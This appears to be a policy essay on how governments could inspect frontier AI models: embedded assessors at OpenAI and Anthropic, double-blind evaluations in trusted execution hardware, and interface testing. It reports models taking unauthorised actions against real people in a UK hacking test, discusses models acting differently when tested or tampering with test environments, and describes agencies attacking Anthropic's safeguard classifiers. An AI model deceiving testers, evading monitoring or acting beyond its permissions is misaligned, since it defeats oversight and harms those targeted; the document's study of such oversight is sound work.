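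Both sides need a log of every command run and every file taken off the premises. The developer would use it to investigate a leak, and the agency would use it to prove that a result came from this model. Each should hold a copy that the other can't edit. The agency can bar uncleared engineers from reading entries that contain classified questions, and the developer can require that entries with raw activations stay in the building.

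When the inspection ends, the developer closes the inspectors' accounts, takes back the machines and deletes any versions of the model that the inspectors fine-tuned. Hurel and colleagues list "access persistence" among their seven security risks and recommend time limits on access. A company might also end an inspection early because the results look bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that the agreement should state when the company may restrict or revoke access. The agency can refuse to sign off until it has its results, and should keep a right to return.

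### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Private assessors have begun working inside the leading companies under terms that resemble parts of this procedure. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms.

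| Assessor | Subject | What it may see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internals, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples from that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
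| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

Only Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is clearly allowed to look at activations. METR has access to checkpoints, which are sets of weights saved during training, but its terms describe this access as sampling, which means running the checkpoints and reading their output. Apollo's terms also mention access to checkpoints but don't specify whether its staff may examine the weights themselves. None of these terms includes taking weights away.

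Of the four, Goodfire's work is the closest to white-box inspection but the least like an independent audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

The other assessors will publish reports, with restrictions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in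 early December. Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results.

If Transluce objects to a restriction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation, so no outside body rules on the dispute. Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which at least lets readers know where the gaps are.

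These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access, and safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible and is glad the programme exists, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

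"Employee-level access" would be a poor standard for inspecting weights. As RAND pointed out, most employees don't need flexible access to the full weights, and a careful company won't give it to them. OpenAI could fully keep Altman's promise of such access without letting assessors read any activations. A government that wants white-box access should list the tools its inspectors need.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

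Anthropic has gone further in opening its offices. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company hardware, desks and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

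METR's first big report from inside Anthropic appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company for the eleven weeks ending on October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

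METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. In its main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

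A copy of Claude's weights would have been almost no help in finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development. The weights don't record how many researchers the company employs, how much computing power it uses, or how fast its unreleased models are improving. To learn these things, a government needs people or documents from inside the company.

METR's visit is weaker evidence that white-box inspection works, because the internal data METR reviewed was mostly company records and the published account doesn't describe a study of weights or activations. The visit does show that a frontier developer can host outsiders for eleven weeks and let them reach a conclusion the developer might not have chosen to publish.

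### Who controls what leaves the building

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

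Anthropic therefore controlled most of the evidence but not the conclusion, which is a real achievement for METR because the conclusion was awkward for its host. In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

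In its separate review of that document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider without access to the private version would have been much less likely to notice the problem.

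Readers still have to trust METR's account of how it got from the redacted evidence to its estimate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of loss-of-control risk is too young for readers to rely on auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. Financial auditors check structured claims against settled standards, but AI companies rarely make such claims, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't use it to find mistakes in the auditors' reasoning or develop better methods.

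A developer can misuse redaction, but some secrecy is justified. A safety report that explained in detail how Anthropic doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the delay needs a limit, or the company could use it to suppress a finding.

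OpenAI's agreement with Transluce contains a better example for governments. The public will get a version that OpenAI may redact, but the Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings. A law on inspection could put a small group of cleared officials in the committee's place. The officials who have to act on the report could then read all of it, while the developer's secrets stayed hidden from competitors.

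### What would differ for government inspectors

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are private bodies that work inside these companies by agreement. If a company refuses them something, about the most they can do is tell the public or withdraw. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. A private assessor that did this would write a harsher report. A regulator could also fine the company or block a release, if Congress gave it the power. Some members of Congress want to place government evaluators inside AI companies.

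Inspectors with security clearances could also check things that METR can't, such as whether a model can describe the classified steps in building a weapon. They could compare what they find with intelligence about foreign attempts to steal the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that audits at AAL-4 will probably need government involvement for these reasons, and for legitimacy and enforcement.

Redaction would be a smaller problem for the government because inspectors would report to officials who can read the full evidence under secrecy rules, whereas METR writes for everyone, including Anthropic's competitors. But the public might learn less than it does now, because a classified inspection could end without any public report, while METR can announce that a company has removed evidence.

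Developers have more to fear from officials than from METR. An inspector's notes could reach another agency that buys from the company, regulates it or is fighting it in court. Anthropic, for example, spent much of 2026 in litigation with the Pentagon. A developer would reasonably want a rule that inspectors may use what they learn only for safety and security. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that access agreements specify permitted uses, but a company would trust a statute more than an agency's promise. Existing research on secure access is of limited help because the framework of Hurel and colleagues deliberately excludes government regulators and law enforcement.

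Government inspections need not take many people. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks, or roughly a dozen full-time staff, though white-box testing would add to that. Finding qualified people may be harder than paying for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. It proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but letting other experts take part if they disclose their holdings.

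## The case for remote inspection inside encrypted hardware

An inspector who types a secret question into a machine on the developer's premises has to trust the developer not to read it. Remote inspection avoids this by running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the government.

### Two secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases like a developer that won't release its weights and a government that won't reveal its test questions. There is a privacy problem if the set of things the model's owner wants to hide (P_M) overlaps with the set of things the evaluator needs from the owner (R_E). It is mutual if what the evaluator wants to hide (P_E) also overlaps with what the owner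 needs from the evaluator (R_M). For example, an evaluator may want to hide its code, while the developer needs to know that the code won't copy the weights.

Some evaluators already keep their best questions away from developers' servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark, who tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. This caution is reasonable, since *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that benchmark questions leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. A contract can forbid the developer from logging prompts, but the prompts still arrive as readable text, and someone may save them by mistake.

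Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but developers rarely allow it. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

A TEE can let the evaluator test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. For this to work, the evaluator has to be sure that its code ran on the weights, and the developer has to be sure that only a score will come out.

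### How a TEE protects a secret

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. NVIDIA does this for its H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support confidential computing. Most AI models run on GPUs.

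When a TEE starts, the main processor creates a new key and encrypts everything the TEE holds in memory. It destroys the key when the TEE stops. NVIDIA leaves the memory inside the package of its H100 GPU unencrypted because it considers that memory safe from "everyday physical attack tools". Hardware firewalls keep the operator out. Data is encrypted only while it travels between the GPU and the main processor.

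The software inside the TEE has to read the questions, so encryption can't protect them from it. Each side therefore needs to know what that software is. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip lists these hashes in its signed report, the attestation.

The report must include a random number that the government sends with its request, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the TEE created when it started. The government uses that key to set up its encrypted connection, so no other machine can take the TEE's place halfway through.

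A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what the software does. To let others check that, the people who write it need to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and the same hash. A government could compile the code itself or rely on others to do so, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

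Each side releases its secret only if every hash matches, and a developer can automate this check. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a key service that releases the key to the weights only when the request comes from a TEE with the right report.

This approach still requires some trust in the chipmaker, because Intel and AMD keep their lowest layers of firmware closed and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this a limited risk, because every customer's chip runs the same firmware and a cloud company can't alter it for one victim. They argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chipmaker to break the guarantees. This might reassure a developer less when the inspector is a government, which has more ways to pressure a chipmaker than a rival company does. But a developer that already runs its models on the same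 chips already accepts much of that risk.

### How each side can hide part of its code

An ordinary TEE protects one customer from the cloud company. A double-blind test also has to protect two customers from each other.

This is easy if both can read the whole program. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They write a short program that compares two numbers and prints a name, check that the TEE is running it, and each send in a balance.

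When an evaluator tests a developer's model, neither side wants to show the other its whole program. The developer's code reveals the model's architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator looks for dangerous abilities. Each side would have to approve code that it can't fully read and that might send its own secrets to the other.

Trask and colleagues solve this by looking at the individual operations in the code. Even a secret architecture consists of ordinary operations supplied by open-source libraries like PyTorch, such as adding two tables of numbers. Adding two tables can't open a network connection, so the two sides can agree on an allow-list of operations that can't send data out. Each side may then black out any parts of its code that use only operations on the list. A tool called syft-restrict checks this and certifies the result.

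For example, a developer might hide 40 lines of code that describe the model's layers. The evaluator would see 40 blacked-out lines and a guarantee that they contain only permitted arithmetic. It would learn little about the architecture, but it would know that those lines can't send the evaluator's questions to the developer. The allow-list doesn't prevent hidden code from leaking information inside an approved result, so the two sides also have to limit what the result contains.

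### The seven steps

OpenMined's software, PySyft, manages the exchange. Trask and colleagues describe it in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and test code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts a TEE, perhaps in a commercial cloud, and pays for it. The host can switch the TEE off but has no other special power over it.
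3. Each side asks the TEE for its signed report.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real code, with any redactions, and its real weights or questions.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, checks that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, and approves the run.
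7. Once both have approved, the TEE runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed.

The off switch in step 2 lets a developer that hosts the TEE stop a test, but the developer can't see the questions or answers, so it would struggle to stop only the tests that were going badly.

### The pilots

The 2024 rehearsal by the UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined was tiny. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the three organisations ran GPT-2 on five rows of public biology data, using one H100 in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

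Beers and Toner consider the rehearsal a success because each side could approve or deny every computation. But the outside researcher could see the model's entire architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2, though a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept it.

On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's closed models, in which Google DeepMind and its partners used real secrets. The model ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory in Google's own cloud.

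The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one test with prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses. Singapore's test is the best precedent for a government because a state body tested a company's closed model without revealing its prompts or receiving a copy of the model.

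The model was small, though. At two bytes per weight, 80 gigabytes holds at most 40 billion weights, or 4% of the weights in a trillion-parameter model. Trask and colleagues also report no scores, so the pilots are evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety.

Hiding the answers from the developer also makes problems harder to fix. If a model gives dangerous instructions in a double-blind test, its developer may learn only that the score was bad. To help the developer fix the problem, the agency would have to reveal some of the questions and then replace them before the next test.

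### What the evaluators still had to trust

Trask and colleagues admit that the 2026 pilots fell short of the full design in several ways. The allow-list works only if the model's code consists of open-source operations. Rewriting Flash-Lite that way would have taken too much engineering, so Google ran some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the list. AVERI knew about this and accepted it.

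The evaluators also couldn't fully check the operating system. Google publishes its source code, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody else can reproduce the individual builds, because the process uses private signing keys.

Finally, Google's service signed and verified the attestation report. This weakens the argument that a cloud company would need a chipmaker's help to cheat. The evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and helped confirm that the cloud was working as it should.

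The paper's claim of "cryptographic guarantees" is therefore too strong for these pilots. They did improve on an ordinary interface, where a developer can save prompts by accident, because Google would probably have had to cheat deliberately to save them. That should be enough to keep a benchmark out of training data, but an agency seems very unlikely to send questions about nuclear weapons on the same terms.

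A government could fix much of this by hosting the test in another company's cloud and checking the attestation itself. NVIDIA lets customers verify its GPUs locally on an isolated network, although their list of revoked chips may then be out of date. Removing the uninspected code would take work by the developer, which a government could require as a condition of the test.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that TEEs could help contain advanced models during tests of skills such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems too hopeful, because the chip measures software as it loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the chip has signed its report. If a model did the same, it might not change the hash or halt the machine.

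### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 post in which NVIDIA says only that performance is "close to" normal when the GPU does a lot of computing for each byte of input. In a later benchmark study of the H100, *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) did find an overhead below 5% for most typical queries to language models.

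The overhead depends heavily on the software. On newer chips, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a throughput loss of 1.0% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured from about 1% to more than 100% extra delay per token. Their company, Tinfoil, sells this kind of hosting, so it had little reason to exaggerate the overhead.

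The GPU calculates at full speed in protected mode, but each exchange of data or commands with the main processor takes longer. Software can make these delays less frequent by bundling many commands together. The slowdown was worst when the machine handled few requests at once, because the delays then made up a larger share of the total time.

None of this matters much for a government test, because doubling the delay per token would only make an afternoon's test take a day.

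Model size is a more serious limit. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a trillion-parameter model would need four such machines linked together. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters of this kind as their next milestone.

But a single machine can already run models well beyond Flash-Lite. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which encrypt the links between them. On the older H100 and H200, NVIDIA leaves those links unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode to improve performance. Clusters may also create new leaks. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model.

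### Attestable Audits

A double-blind test measures how one set of weights performs, but the developer may serve different weights to its customers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that connects the tested weights to the ones customers use.

First, the developer can compress the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement that the smaller version came from the original. A TEE then runs the auditor's code and questions on the model, signs a statement tying the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes that statement in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in a TEE that checks the weights against the log and stops if they don't match. The customer's answer comes with signed evidence that the audited model produced it.

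PySyft's procedure lacks this last step. A regulator that approved a model could let anyone check that the developer was still using the same weights. But the developer would have to serve its customers from TEEs, which is a much bigger commitment than setting one up for a test.

The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on Amazon's TEEs, which use ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for an uncompressed version on a GPU. They report that the TEE version cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU version, but that ratio matches their run on ordinary processors without a TEE. Their prices were $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the TEE version and $0.12 for the GPU version, which is about 48 times as much. The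 more recent measurements suggest that protected GPUs would remove most of this cost.

Compression is a weak point that faster chips don't fix. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the full-precision one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the full-precision model 58.9%, though a difference in how much text they could take in explains part of the gap. A regulator should insist on auditing the version that customers use.

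Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also puts the secrets at more risk, because an attacker can steal them by breaking any one of the TEEs.

### White-box work in a TEE

The Gemini pilots were black-box tests. The weights were in the TEE, but the evaluators read only the model's answers. Other groups have shown, mostly on open models, that TEEs can support deeper inspection.

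Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, recorded the activations of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips in protected mode. It used vLLM-Lens, an interpretability tool from the UK institute. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that protected mode slowed the work by 33% to 38%. Nearly all of the slowdown came from how the tool copies out activations at each layer. It makes the main processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time, and protected mode slows each exchange.

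Fine-tuning also works in protected mode. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, and lost 18% to 32% of the normal speed. Training calculates gradients at every step, so the hardware can calculate them. But this was a speed test by one company, with no second party and no secrets to protect.

| Kind of work | What has run in protected hardware | What is still only a proposal |
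| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with real secrets on both sides | The same test on a model that needs several linked machines |
| Reading activations | GLM-5.1, an open model | An outside evaluator doing this on a closed model |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, both open | An evaluator training a closed model on secret data |
| Gradients for inputs, steering, and tracing which parts of the model handle a token | Only the gradients that training itself uses | Pour Demain's design for offering all three to evaluators |

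Fine-tuning in a TEE could weaken one of the better arguments for a government copy, that a model trained on classified data may memorize some of it. The new weights would exist only in encrypted form, and nobody could read them after the processor destroyed the key. The government could perhaps save them for its next session under a key that only another approved TEE could obtain. Nobody appears to have tried this with a closed model.

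Evaluators still lack an interface for studying a closed model's internals without extracting its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes one, together with controls on what leaves the TEE. It calls the underlying hardware "production-ready" but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) was more cautious about the hardware. It estimated that secure evaluations in TEEs were one to four years away, and said they might need new chips because it was unclear how well current ones would resist an attacker.

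### Approving the code

Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. That time is manageable for a fixed set of questions, which the two sides can approve once and run many times. It is a much bigger problem for exploratory work, where each result suggests the next experiment. An inspector looking for hidden behaviour might want to try 30 small experiments in a day. If each took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 rehearsal, they would take 14 hours. The two sides could save most of that time by approving a set of tools in advance and letting the inspector combine them freely.

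Exploratory work is easier on site, where an inspector can get answers from the developer's engineers in person. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" and turned to remote methods. On-site work looks more feasible now, with METR at Anthropic and four assessors starting at OpenAI. Remote inspection is still better when a government wants to keep its questions secret, or to repeat the same test on every new model without sending people each time.

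Officials can't learn much about the company from a remote test, just as they can't from a copy of the weights, though TEEs might help a little. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, put an AI auditor in a TEE and let it read private files, but allowed it to give outsiders only four replies (true, false, unsure or error). Each reply carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. The prototype checked the code behind 21 computer science papers. The owner of the files can plant instructions in them to fool the auditor, and the system records such attempts but can't prevent them. A system like this would be a poor substitute for an inspector, but a government could use it to decide where to send one.

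### CAISI and OpenMined

The US government has started to study these methods. In March 2026, CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay secret. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for secrecy and says the work will use PySyft.

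The research agreement gives CAISI no new inspection rights. NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards. Its example of what evaluators might measure is AI's effect on workers' productivity, which is very different from testing for weapons knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that anyone has put in place. CAISI could narrow that gap by repeating Singapore's test with a larger American model, on machines that the model's developer doesn't control. NIST's announcement names no developer that has agreed to take part.

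## The case for testing through an interface, and the experiments that bear on it

Most of the harm that officials fear from an AI model would come through its outputs. A terrorist would read the model's instructions for making a pathogen, or an AI agent would hack a company by sending commands. On this view, a government can learn almost everything it needs by sending prompts and reading the answers, as long as the developer turns off the safeguards that hide what the model can do. It wouldn't need a copy of the weights, inspectors in the developer's building or encrypted hardware.

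### What outputs can reveal

A developer can give officials a helpful-only version of its model and switch off the filters around it. If that version can't help a novice design a weapon, the public version almost certainly can't either. Officials can also run the same test on both versions to measure how well the safeguards work.

Behavioural tests can reveal serious problems. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two models that had internet access and key safety filters turned off. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol). They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI could see all this without examining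 the models' activations. But it still doesn't fully understand why the models turned to real targets, and studying more outputs may not explain it.

Testing outputs is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a tester tries n independent prompts and sees no bad answer, the true rate of bad answers could still be about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. After 10,000 clean answers, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model answers a billion prompts, that could mean 300,000 bad answers. An inspector who reads activations also has to choose which prompts to run, so white-box access doesn't remove this problem, though the inspector learns more from each prompt.

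Both calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. If it recognises a test and behaves better, even 10,000 clean answers might be no evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. The case for interface-only testing depends heavily on whether a model can hide things from testers who see only its outputs, and researchers have begun to test this directly.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

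CAISI's public description of its work fits the interface view fairly well. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on May 5, 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had already renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release.

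By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

The announcement doesn't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, or explain how classified testing works. A developer could install a model on a government network, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, or officials could query it from a secure room at the company. The count of 40 evaluations is also hard to interpret, because a quick check of one skill and a two-month study would each count as one.

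CAISI's role has since become less clear. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the agency's new name, describes the agency's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISSI still helps other agencies with their evaluations, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret networks, now leads classified tests of hacking ability.

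The public also sees less of the work. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, announced a letter from the North Carolina Republican asking the White House to reverse this. NIST has since listed assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the pause wasn't total, but anyone can download those models' weights. Without similar reports on closed American models, outsiders can't judge how much CAISI learns from the access it has.

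### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed several departments to create, within 60 days, a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide which models fall into that category.

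The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to other "trusted partners", who get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's access may therefore end well before the public release. The order also says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence for new models.

The order's key word for the custody debate is "access", which either an interface or a copy of the weights would satisfy. The order also requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and safeguards against disloyal insiders. These measures would make sense for a copy, but also for early access through an interface, since a leaked password to an unreleased model with its filters off would be valuable too.

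### What is public about the framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Officials reviewed it with leading AI companies the next day, and most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings.

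According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release instead of early ones, which makes the results more relevant to the public but leaves less time to fix any problems. Various officials will carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

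Axios reports that during the review, models would be "stored in high-security environments" with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If that is right, the framework would limit a company's use of its own unreleased model, which many earlier proposals failed to do.

These environments might be the developer's own servers, run under stricter rules, or government systems holding a copy of the model. The word "stored" suggests a copy, but it comes from a journalist's summary of what sources remembered from a meeting. Nobody outside the process can therefore say whether the main US testing programme already involves transferring weights.

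Attempts to find out about the US government's secret AI evaluation framework have mostly failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, and in September the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was redacted. In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

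*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA wants to see more models, and that its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests using government-funded research centres with cleared staff, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Independent assessment would be a sensible check whichever form of access the government uses, because a poor test gives unreliable results even when the tester has the full weights.

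### What deeper access added at Anthropic

Government testers can get much more access than customers have, without getting the weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two agencies attacked the company's safeguards, concentrating on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get harmful answers out of Claude. The agencies tested several versions of these filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

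Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the filters before they went into use. It also provided models with every level of protection, from none to full, so that the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to better-protected ones. Helpful-only versions let them check how harmful the resulting answers were. Anthropic shared internal documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. It also let the testers see the filters' scores for each exchange, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close.

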